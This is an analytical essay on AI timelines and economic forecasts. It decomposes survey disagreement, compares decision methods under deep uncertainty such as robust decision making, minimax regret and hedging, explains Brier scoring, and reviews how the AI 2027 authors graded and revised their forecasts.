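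The average probability of rapid progress is 25%, and the scenarios' expected values are 5.36 points apart. The variance between scenarios is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36², or 5.39. The total variance is 6.05, so 89% of it is between the scenarios and 11% is within them.

The 89% doesn't measure disagreement, so it can't be read as the share of disagreement that comes from the weights. Suppose A and B both gave rapid progress a 25% probability and both expected growth of 7.6% with it and 2.24% without it. They would agree about everything, but the variance between scenarios would still be 5.39, all of it from their shared uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

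The next step separates that uncertainty from disagreement. A's uncertainty about the scenario is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and B's is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, for an average of 0.165. The variance of their two probabilities, 40% and 10%, is 0.15², or 0.0225. Multiplying the average and the variance by 5.36² gives 4.74 for uncertainty and 0.65 for disagreement.

The variance within the scenarios splits in the same way. The forecasters' own uncertainty about growth contributes 0.47, because each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.9 points with rapid progress and 0.6 without it. The differences between A's and B's expectations for the same scenario contribute 0.19.

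| Part of the variance | What it measures | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios, within forecasters | Uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known | 0.47 | 8% |
| Within scenarios, between forecasters | Disagreement about growth in the same scenario | 0.19 | 3% |
| Between scenarios, within forecasters | Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.74 | 78% |
| Between scenarios, between forecasters | Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.65 | 11% |

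Only the second and last rows measure disagreement, and the weights account for 77% of their sum. Comparing the means gives a higher share, 88% (1.44 out of 1.64), partly because differences in opposite directions can cancel out when they aren't squared.

### What the economists disagreed about

The survey's results look nothing like the example. The table shows the four shares for economists' forecasts.

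| Forecast | Uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Wealth share, 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
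| Wealth share, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Uncertainty is much larger than disagreement in every row. The economists' disagreement was almost entirely about what would happen to the economy within a scenario. For growth in 2030, this disagreement was more than fifty times as large as the disagreement about which scenario would happen.

The other groups show the same pattern. AI experts disagreed most about participation in 2050. Disagreement about what would happen within each scenario made up 62% of the total variance, while disagreement about which scenario would occur made up less than 1%. Participation in 2050 was also the only published result for AI experts in which disagreement exceeded uncertainty.

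Listing these scenarios with everyone's probabilities would therefore have shown very little of the economists' disagreement about growth. Readers would also have needed each economist's growth forecast for each scenario.

Economists disagreed about how likely each scenario was, but this disagreement made little difference to their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. In the median forecasts, rapid progress adds about one percentage point to annual growth in 2025–2029. Raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds only 0.13 points to the overall forecast, while the middle half of economists' overall forecasts spanned one point, from 2% to 3%.

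In February 2026, 54 economists on the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Their median probability for rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main sample, yet the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both. This also suggests that a person's view of AI progress is a poor predictor of their view of the economy. However, the two samples differ in more than their dates, so the comparison doesn't prove that economists became more optimistic about AI without changing their minds about growth.

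The result also depends on the gap between the growth rates people expect in each scenario, because the variance from disagreement about the weights grows with the square of that gap. If economists had expected rapid progress to add seven points to growth instead of one, and nothing else had changed, that variance would have been 49 times as large, nearly equal to the variance from their disagreement within scenarios. A and B expect gaps of 6 and 3.6 points, and they also disagree more about the weights than most of the economists did, so in their example disagreement about the weights contributes more variance than disagreement within scenarios.

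### Why Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion

Published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ far more than the economists in the survey did. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 of them. They range from 0.07 percentage points of added annual growth, forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 percentage points, from Epoch AI's GATE model. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) estimates the difference between such extremes at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

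Acemoglu's calculation illustrates why Cunningham blamed assumptions about AI. Acemoglu used estimates that 20% of tasks in the American economy are exposed to AI and that businesses could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying these gives 4.6% of all tasks. With the savings he expected on each task, productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. If AI could take over ten times as many tasks with the same savings on each, the same economic formula would give about 7%.

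Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complains that Acemoglu's forecast, and a higher one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, effectively assume that AI will not improve. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead assume in their main AGI scenario that machines will be able to do all work within 20 years, and their model produces growth of about 18% a year. All these forecasts are conditional on assumptions about AI progress, and those assumptions differ so much that they alone could explain most of the gap between the forecasts.

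Published model results don't always match their authors' beliefs. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, said he did not expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years, even though the model produced that result with some reasonable inputs. Treating the result as Erdil's forecast overstates his disagreement with Acemoglu. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people what they believed and giving everyone the same scenarios.

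Cunningham's conclusion may hold for the models but not for the people in the survey, and it fits some models better than others. In GATE, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. The economists in the survey expected 3.5% growth in the late 2040s even if AI could do most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Adoption explains part of this gap, because AI automates a task only when people use it for that task. But Cunningham counted the speed of adoption as a question about economics, so he would have to classify much of this disagreement as economic.

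Cunningham also noticed that Metaculus users in October 2025 forecast rapid progress in AI capabilities but little change in economic variables. He suggested that uncertainty or disagreement among the users might be hiding more dramatic expectations. A group median can hide such expectations, but the survey's median economist forecast fairly ordinary growth even when assuming rapid AI progress.

Some descriptions of the debate combine the two sources of disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) divides opinion about AI and work into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the patient expect gradual change over several decades, and the excited expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it removes. These camps merge disagreement about the pace of AI progress with disagreement about the barriers to adoption. A person could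 be in the patient camp because they expect slow progress or because they expect slow adoption, and a reader who knows only their camp can't tell which.

### What counts as an effect of AI

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists mainly disagree about the economic effects of "highly capable AI systems", but their appendix supports a weaker claim. For 2050, about 64% of the disagreement about growth within scenarios, and 81% of the disagreement about participation, comes from the futures without rapid progress. Those futures carry more weight because economists consider them far more likely. In the rapid scenario itself, however, the variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2050 is over three times as large.

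Some of the disagreement within scenarios may have nothing to do with AI. Suppose two economists expect AI to have the same effect, but one expects high immigration and the other expects very little. Their forecasts for participation in 2050 will differ in every scenario, and the decomposition will count this as disagreement within scenarios. Comparing how much each person's forecast changes from slow to rapid progress would remove much of this disagreement, but the published decomposition doesn't do that.

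Another problem with the 2050 forecasts is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two people who assume slow progress until then may still disagree about whether AI will outperform humans in 2035. They disagree about AI capabilities, but because both are forecasting within the slow scenario, they appear to disagree about economics. Some of the long-run disagreement the paper reports could therefore be the kind Cunningham had in mind. This problem affects the 2030 results much less, and they show the same pattern.

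The scenarios are also broad. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that each one combines abilities such as programming and household robotics, and that two people who assume rapid progress may imagine different machines. One may also expect AI to barely reach the rapid scenario, while the other expects it to go far beyond. Respondents' written explanations suggest that those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. This shared tendency reduces the problem, but by an unknown amount.

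The decomposition combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario because the survey asked for ranges only for the overall and rapid-progress forecasts. This leaves out economists' largest disagreement about AI, which was over the probability of slow progress. The omission probably matters little for growth in 2030, because the median forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points. A rough calculation from the spread of the weights suggests that the missing disagreement is less than 2% of the total variance.

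### Fitted curves and small groups

Respondents gave three values for each range, which they thought the outcome had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. The researchers fitted a curve to these values. For growth they used a normal distribution, which is symmetrical and gives very little probability to extreme values. It suits someone who expects growth of about 2.5%, give or take a point or two, much better than someone who thinks rapid progress will probably bring 4% growth but might bring 20%. For participation and wealth, which can't go below 0% or above 100%, the researchers used a different curve with fixed limits.

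The survey didn't ask for a range for the case without rapid progress, so the researchers calculated that case's mean and variance from the other answers. This sometimes gave an impossible negative variance, which can happen when a respondent gives a narrow overall range but a high probability to a very uncertain rapid scenario. According to the paper's main text, 11–21% of economists' distributions were inconsistent in this way, depending on the question, while a table in its appendix gives 6–16%. The researchers excluded these distributions. If the excluded respondents had unusual views of rapid progress, the remaining forecasts would understate the disagreement about it.

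The expert groups were small. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, only two of whom came from their list of especially well-known economists. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but not those of the AI experts. People willing to spend a working day on a survey may differ from their colleagues in ways that such adjustments can't correct. The published shares have no margins of error, so small differences between the groups mean little, though a fiftyfold difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

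Respondents may also have kept their forecasts too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question. If this made their growth forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario too low, the scenarios would look more alike than they should, and disagreement about their probabilities would seem less important than it is.

### Growth is not an arrival date

The survey asked about the economy, and the result could be very different for AI timelines. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 6.7% probability and another gives it 20%, and both are asked how likely AI is to outperform every freelance programmer by the end of 2030. They would probably agree that this is very likely in the rapid scenario, say 95%, and unlikely otherwise, say 5%. Their overall answers would then be 11% and 23%, and the whole difference would come from the probabilities they gave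 to rapid progress. The same difference in probabilities would change a growth forecast by only about an eighth of a percentage point.

Forecasters' disagreement about other outcomes may have almost nothing to do with the weights they give each scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate about AI risk, the two groups almost agreed on the chance of powerful AI by 2100 but remained far apart on the chance of catastrophe.

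## Which serves decisions better?

Disagreement about AI timelines matters to a decision only if it changes what somebody should do. Suppose a government can buy a precaution that costs 2 and prevents a loss of 10 if AI arrives early, but achieves nothing if AI arrives late. If the probability of early arrival is p, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 10p, so it is worth buying if p is above 20%.

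Two advisers, Ana and Ben, accept the same two scenarios. Ana gives early arrival a 60% chance and Ben gives it 10%.

| Option | Cost if AI is early | Cost if AI is late | Expected cost for Ana | Expected cost for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 10 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Precaution | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ana should recommend the precaution and Ben should oppose it, and a scenario set without weights wouldn't show why. But they can settle the matter by agreeing on whether the probability is above or below 20%, even if they disagree on the exact figure.

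A different precaution costs 0.5 and prevents a separate loss of 10. It is worth taking whenever early arrival is more than 5% likely, so Ana and Ben should both want it. If it cost 7, neither should. The threshold probability is the cost divided by the loss, and the advisers' disagreement affects the decision only when that threshold falls between their two probabilities.

The threshold also depends on values. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. Someone who put the loss at 3 instead of 10 would justify giving up 2 to prevent it only if early arrival were at least 67% likely, so even Ana's probability would be too low.

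### Planning without agreed probabilities

Governments often have to act while their advisers still disagree. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of looking for the best plan for one predicted date. They compare this to defence planning, where a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 needs a thorough plan even if it is unlikely, and planners don't wait until they agree on the odds. By the same reasoning, an AI scenario deserves a plan if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and has received too little preparation.

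They then separate policies that are useful on any timeline from policies whose value depends on the timeline. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination would help whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense mainly if transformative AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense mainly if it isn't.

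Like the precaution that costs 0.5, the policies in the first group cost little compared with what they might prevent, so people with very different forecasts can support them. But they don't help in every scenario. According to RAND's report, many of the preparations it proposes might not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

For security policy, it recommends assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would do far more harm than developing the means to test for it earlier than necessary. This is the threshold argument with a larger loss. If early arrival would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 10, a precaution costing 2 would be worth taking at any probability above 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

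Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the same arithmetic can justify almost any precaution. They also describe drawbacks that are easy to overlook: start-ups find it harder than large companies to comply with new rules, badly designed limits can block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the research that people never begin. If these raised the cost of the first precaution from 2 to 7, Ana should oppose it too. People who want to plan for short timelines therefore need an estimate of the precautions' costs as well as a frightening scenario.

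### How robust decision making works

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study, describes a method called robust decision making for planning under "deep uncertainty". This is when people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are or how good each outcome would be. The aim is to find a plan that does reasonably well across many plausible futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them.

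*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains the steps with the example of a Southern California water agency. The agency's 2005 plan relied on more groundwater and recycled water but didn't consider climate change.

1. The agency and the analysts agreed on the goals, the available actions and the main uncertainties. They counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, came out at least 20% above the original best estimate.
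2. The analysts ran a computer model of the plan in 200 cases, each with different assumptions about matters such as the climate and the price of imported water. The plan failed in about 120.
3. They looked for what the failures had in common. High costs came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain or snow, less of it reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imports than expected.
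4. They compared changes to the plan. Keeping the same early investments, but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand and responding if it was, reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and water storage as well, which failed in 25.

The analysts call this running the analysis "backward". They start with a plan and look for the assumptions that would make another plan better, rather than deriving a plan from a forecast. For Ana and Ben, the result would be the 20% threshold.

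RAND's work on terrorism insurance shows why scenario sets can help when a forecast is controversial. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the result depended most on the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. It found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any share above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee, and Lempert and colleagues, judging their own work, say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

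Applying the method to AI is harder without a tested model to run. The 2003 book allows simpler substitutes, including rules based on expert knowledge or a table that lists the result of each action in each future. But if Kokotajlo and Narayanan each filled in that table for the same policy, they might disagree about the entries as much as they disagree about dates.

### Waiting for a warning

The water agency's biggest improvement came from planning to change course. A government could try the same with AI. Suppose it pays 0.3 now to be able to introduce the first precaution quickly, and spends another 2 only if a warning sign appears. If the sign always appears before early arrival and never otherwise, Ana's expected cost is 0.3 + 0.6 × 2, or 1.5, and Ben's is 0.3 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.5. Each expects a lower cost than under the option they originally preferred, so they can support the same plan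 without settling their disagreement.

But the warning might not come, or the government might ignore it. If this happens in a fraction m of the worlds where AI is early, Ana's expected cost rises to 1.5 + 4.8m and Ben's to 0.5 + 0.8m. Ana would rather buy the precaution now if the warning fails more than about 10% of the time, while Ben would accept a failure rate of up to 62%, so their disagreement about timelines leads them to disagree about how reliable the warning has to be.

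Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete signs that should make governments reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. They also advise against letting such signs trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. That history suggests a failure rate well above 10%, which strengthens Ana's case for acting now.

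Toby Ord is more pessimistic about waiting. He argues in his essay for Forethought that the uncertainty probably won't be resolved until the events are upon us, when only hurried, blunt responses will be possible.

### Minimax regret

A government that can't wait for a warning and doesn't want to use probabilities needs another way to choose. Lempert and colleagues build on a rule described by the statistician Leonard Savage. The regret of an option in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result that any option would have achieved there:

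Regret(option, future) = best performance in that future − performance of the option in that future

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. For the precaution that costs 2, the regrets are:

| Option | Regret if AI is early | Regret if AI is late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Precaution | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The government should buy the precaution, whatever Ana and Ben think of the odds. Ben would object that it costs twice as much as the loss he expects it to prevent.

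He could also object that the rule implies a probability. If the precaution costs c, the largest regret is c with it and 10 − c without it, so the rule recommends every precaution that costs less than 5. Someone who considered early arrival exactly 50% likely would take the same precautions. With these two scenarios, using minimax regret amounts to adopting a forecast much closer to Ana's than to Ben's.

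The rule is also very sensitive to the list of scenarios. Suppose somebody adds a future in which AI arrives late and the precaution backfires, perhaps by keeping useful defensive software off the market, at a total cost of 12. Buying the precaution now has a largest regret of 12, compared with 8 for doing nothing, so the recommendation changes to doing nothing. If Ana gave the new future a 1% chance, taken from her probability for the original late-arrival scenario, her expected cost with the precaution would rise only from 2 to 2.1, still far below the 6 she expects without it.

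Anderson and Zachary (2023) likewise warn planners about minimax rules, finding that a small number of scenarios can drive the result. They do see the appeal of these rules for public decisions, since nobody has to determine a probability for each scenario. Lempert and colleagues list further problems that Savage himself described. One person's view can count as much as a view held by a hundred, and participants can manipulate the outcome by misrepresenting their opinions.

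### How probabilities come back in

Robust decision making is more flexible than minimax regret because a plan can do badly in a few extreme futures and still be acceptable. But analysts still have to choose which futures to include. Lempert and colleagues call a future plausible if no available information can refute it, and they advise including doubtful cases because leaving out an important one is the worse mistake. Hardly any date for AGI can be refuted, so this definition rules out few futures.

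Counting failures also gives each case a weight. The water agency's final plan failed in 25 of 200 cases, or 12.5%. If each of those 25 deserved three times the weight of every other case, the failure rate would be 30%. Someone who says a plan "works in most futures" has either assumed the cases are equally important or chosen them in proportion to how likely each kind of future is.

RAND can recommend planning for every plausible and consequential scenario, but a government that spends nine-tenths of its budget preparing for AI to arrive early has made a judgement about how much early arrival matters. Others can't tell from the spending whether officials think early arrival is likely or merely very dangerous. If officials wrote down its probability and the loss they expect if it happens, others could challenge each estimate separately.

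The method's defenders can accept much of this. Lempert and colleagues allow probabilities but prefer to bring them in late, after the analysis has reduced the number of important uncertainties, and to ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. They also want decision-makers to know which futures they have "implicitly classed as unimportant" by choosing a plan. The method therefore works best for finding out which probabilities matter. Ana and Ben can decide on the precaution that costs 0.5 knowing only that the probability is "more than 5%", but to decide on the one that costs 2, someone has to judge whether Ben is right.

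### Spreading effort over the whole distribution

Ord starts from probabilities and takes all of them into account. He argues that a minister who hears that timelines are uncertain can't just assume the one he likes best. He compares the minister to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If the volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't ignore it just because experts also think it may stay quiet.

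Ord divided Kokotajlo's older forecast by US presidential term, which illustrates what planning for the whole distribution could involve. The next term was the most likely, at 35%, but planning only for that term would leave out the other 65% of the probability.

The best way to divide money between periods depends on how much extra money achieves in each. Returns usually diminish because the easiest work gets done first. If they didn't, all the money should go to the period where it does the most expected good. If each doubling of the money spent on a period brings the same benefit when AI arrives in that period, each period's share should be proportional to its probability multiplied by how much good the work would do there. The table shows the split if work is equally effective in every period, which matches the forecast's probabilities, and the split if work aimed at the current term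 is twice as effective.

| When AI arrives | Share of effort, equal effect | Share of effort, double effect in the current term |
|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | 44% |
| Next term | 35% | 27% |
| The term after | 13% | 10% |
| Later | 24% | 19% |

Ord recommends hedging, by which he means putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared if AI arrived early. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on early arrival.

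His example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so he discounts the book's value by 20%. The book is still the better choice if, before the discount, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick project. Someone with shorter timelines who put the chance at 60% would have to expect the book to do more than 2.5 times as much good before the discount.

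Long projects can meet such thresholds because their effects sometimes grow. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

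Long timelines should also change which plans people prefer. Ord advises against relying too heavily on the companies and politicians now in charge, and against making statements that would discredit the speaker if AI came late.

### Do short timelines deserve still more?

Some people who accept broad timelines still think most work on AI risk should focus on early arrival. They argue that early arrival is more dangerous, that each additional person makes more difference now because few people work on the problem, and that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. Ord agrees about the shortage of people, and says it sometimes matters more than the chance that a project will finish too late.

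The argument from danger is weaker than it looks, because the value of the work depends on how much it reduces the risk, and a high risk may be hard to reduce. Suppose a year of work would lower the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 89% if AI arrives early, and from 30% to 27% if it arrives late. The work would then achieve three times as much if AI arrives late.

A better argument is that work aimed at short timelines often remains useful if AI comes late, while a ten-year project is worth little if AI comes in three years. Suppose short-term work is worth 1 if AI comes early and 0.5 if it comes late, while long-term work is worth 0 if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. If p is the probability that AI comes early, short-term work has the higher expected value when p + 0.5(1 − p) > 1 − p, which is when p is more than one-third. If short-term work were worth nothing when AI came late,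 the threshold would be one-half.

Growth, by contrast, favours the long-term project. If that project is a new research field or organisation that ends up three times as valuable, the threshold for short-term work rises to about 71%. Ana should then choose the long-term project, even though she puts the chance of early AI at 60%. With these numbers, her choice depends as much on how fast the project would grow as on her timeline.

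The best choice for one person also depends on what others are doing. If most people who work on AI risk already assume that AI will arrive within a few years, the next person may do more good by preparing for 2040, even if they think 2028 is more likely. Ord isn't sure how far existing work leans towards short timelines, because it is hard to see all of it.

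## Can scenarios and forecasts be checked against events?

Ana and Ben could settle more of their arguments if they knew whose probabilities to trust. The usual test is to compare people's past forecasts with what happened. This works well for the probability of a clearly defined event, less well for a single date, and not at all for a complete set of scenarios without probabilities.

### How to score a probability

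The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave roughly a 90% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030, and Lifland gave 50%.

| Outcome | Kokotajlo's score | Lifland's score |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives by January 2030 | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |
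| It doesn't | (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 | (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero only if q equals p. Kokotajlo expects a score of 0.09 if he reports 90%, and 0.10 if he exaggerates to 100%. Without the squaring, exaggerating would improve his expected score from 0.18 to 0.10.

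A single question can't show who is the better forecaster. If the true chance were 60%, Lifland's forecast would be closer to it, but Kokotajlo would still get the better score 60% of the time. Comparisons therefore average scores over many questions. When Philip Tetlock wrote that teams in the Good Judgment Project were 23% more accurate than individuals, he apparently meant that their Brier scores were 23% lower, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

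Weights on scenarios can be scored in the same way, by adding up the squared errors for all the scenarios. Suppose one forecaster gives early, middle and late arrival 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. If AI arrives early, the first scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26, and the second scores 1.26. If it arrives late, the scores are reversed. If the middle scenario happens, both score 0.86, which gives no reason to trust one forecaster over the other.

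### Sets that can't fail and dates that nearly always do

If a scenario set covers every outcome, no event can count against it, even one that would have astonished its writers. Only a set with gaps can be wrong, and people who write exploratory scenarios usually say that their sets have gaps.

A point forecast such as "November 2027", by contrast, will almost certainly be wrong if it has to match exactly. Someone who spreads the probability evenly over five years gives any particular month a 1.7% chance. Scoring the forecast by its distance from the event is more sensible, but the best date to give depends on the penalty. The mode is best if only an exact match counts, the median if the penalty is the number of years between forecast and event, and the mean if it is the square of that number. Readers can't fairly score a forecaster who publishes one year without saying whether it is a mode,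 median or mean.

Probability distributions over dates can be scored in principle, but many of the forecasts won't resolve for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, for example, put AGI at 2050. The panel's forecasts can be scored early if AGI arrives in 2030, but otherwise nobody will know for a long time whether 2050 was a good median or much too early.

A conditional forecast may never be scored, because its condition may not be met. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that their dates would now assume AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they hadn't been clear about this before and that their supplementary materials had implied the opposite. If a government or a group of companies slows AI development, an automated coder that arrives later than forecast won't count against the forecast.

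### The grading of *AI 2027*

Readers can check some of the numbers in *AI 2027* long before anyone knows whether its main events will happen. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a "pace of progress", which is 1 if the measure moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast.

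| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors put the overall pace at about 65%. They turn a pace into a date by stretching the time since publication in April 2025 (2025.25 as a decimal). They place the automation of coding at the start of 2027, so the new date is

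2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.65 = 2027.9

or late 2027. By the same method, superintelligence would follow in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The authors then moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect computing power and companies' research staff to grow more slowly in future.

The 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first to keep that topic from dominating the result. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice of average alone can move the formula's date for automated coding by a year, from spring 2027 at 84% to spring 2028 at 58%, the lowest of the category averages.

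Some of the individual grades obscure as much detail as the total does. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five, grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model. Compared with the line on the graph they originally published, which contained an error, it grew only 0.66 times as fast. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that an 80% grade for the leading company combined its revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with its valuation, which was behind it.

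The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was far lower, at 17%, mostly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the starting point. They wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Suppose they had predicted that the speed-up would rise from 1.3 to 1.5, and it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The speed-up would have grown by the predicted 0.2, but measured from their original starting point of 1.3, it would show no growth.

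Using a common pace also assumes that events are following the scenario's path, only faster or slower. The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on track. For example, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, and few people used them. But how close the companies are to each other in the race matters more to the plot than either of these predictions. If several are within two months of each other, the committee's decision in autumn 2027 can't happen as written, however fast AI improves.

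The predictions made in words were also harder to grade. The scenario has companies updating their models "frequently", and the authors counted this as correct because releases had become more frequent. A reader objected in the comments that he had taken the word to mean retraining every day or week. The authors graded their own work, so the vaguer predictions gave them more room to be generous, although they published their numerical estimates for others to check.

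By August 2026, they estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the slow SWE-bench result, and some of the predictions about computing power, so the new estimate doesn't show that AI had sped up since the first grading. In the same update they called the scenario's account of mid-2026 "more of a miss". In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and rushes to acquire chips, and they thought they would have heard if this had happened. But they were about right that Chinese models would trail the leading American ones by six months.

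### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have moved their dates both later and earlier since publishing it. During 2025 they moved them later, and by the end of the year Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. They had come to think that AI was speeding up research less than they had assumed, and benchmark scores had risen more slowly than in the scenario.

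In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved the two medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon test, and recent models had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, so at his new rate roughly six months of the revision came from a judgement about what the milestone requires, which no measurement had settled.

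The August update moved Kokotajlo's median to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier to account for the grading, since a pace of 75% implies mid-2027. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress prompted the November update, which moved the authors' dates earlier again, close to those in the original story.

The pattern of a forecaster's revisions can be a test that doesn't require waiting for AGI, though revising a forecast isn't a mistake in itself. A forecaster who expects to move to an earlier date next month should move now, so good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. In thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that people who shortened their timelines after METR's report should have done so months before, since the companies had already described their pace. Three moves in the same direction in 2026 fit that complaint,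 but that would also happen by chance a quarter of the time if both directions were equally likely.

Comparing an old forecast with a newer one does not check it against events. In April 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder, and he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for errors in the model. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had, because the later date now looked more accurate. Neither date had arrived, so he was comparing his old opinion with his current one. The November update moved towards December 2028.

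### Where the expert panel has been overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, also answers questions that resolve soon, and AI has already passed some of its forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

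However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five solutions raised the number of problems AI systems had collectively solved by two.

Time horizons also moved quickly. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Anthropic's Mythos preview had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey ended. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or about six months at the rates Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in April, so the experts' date implies a sharp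 slowdown.

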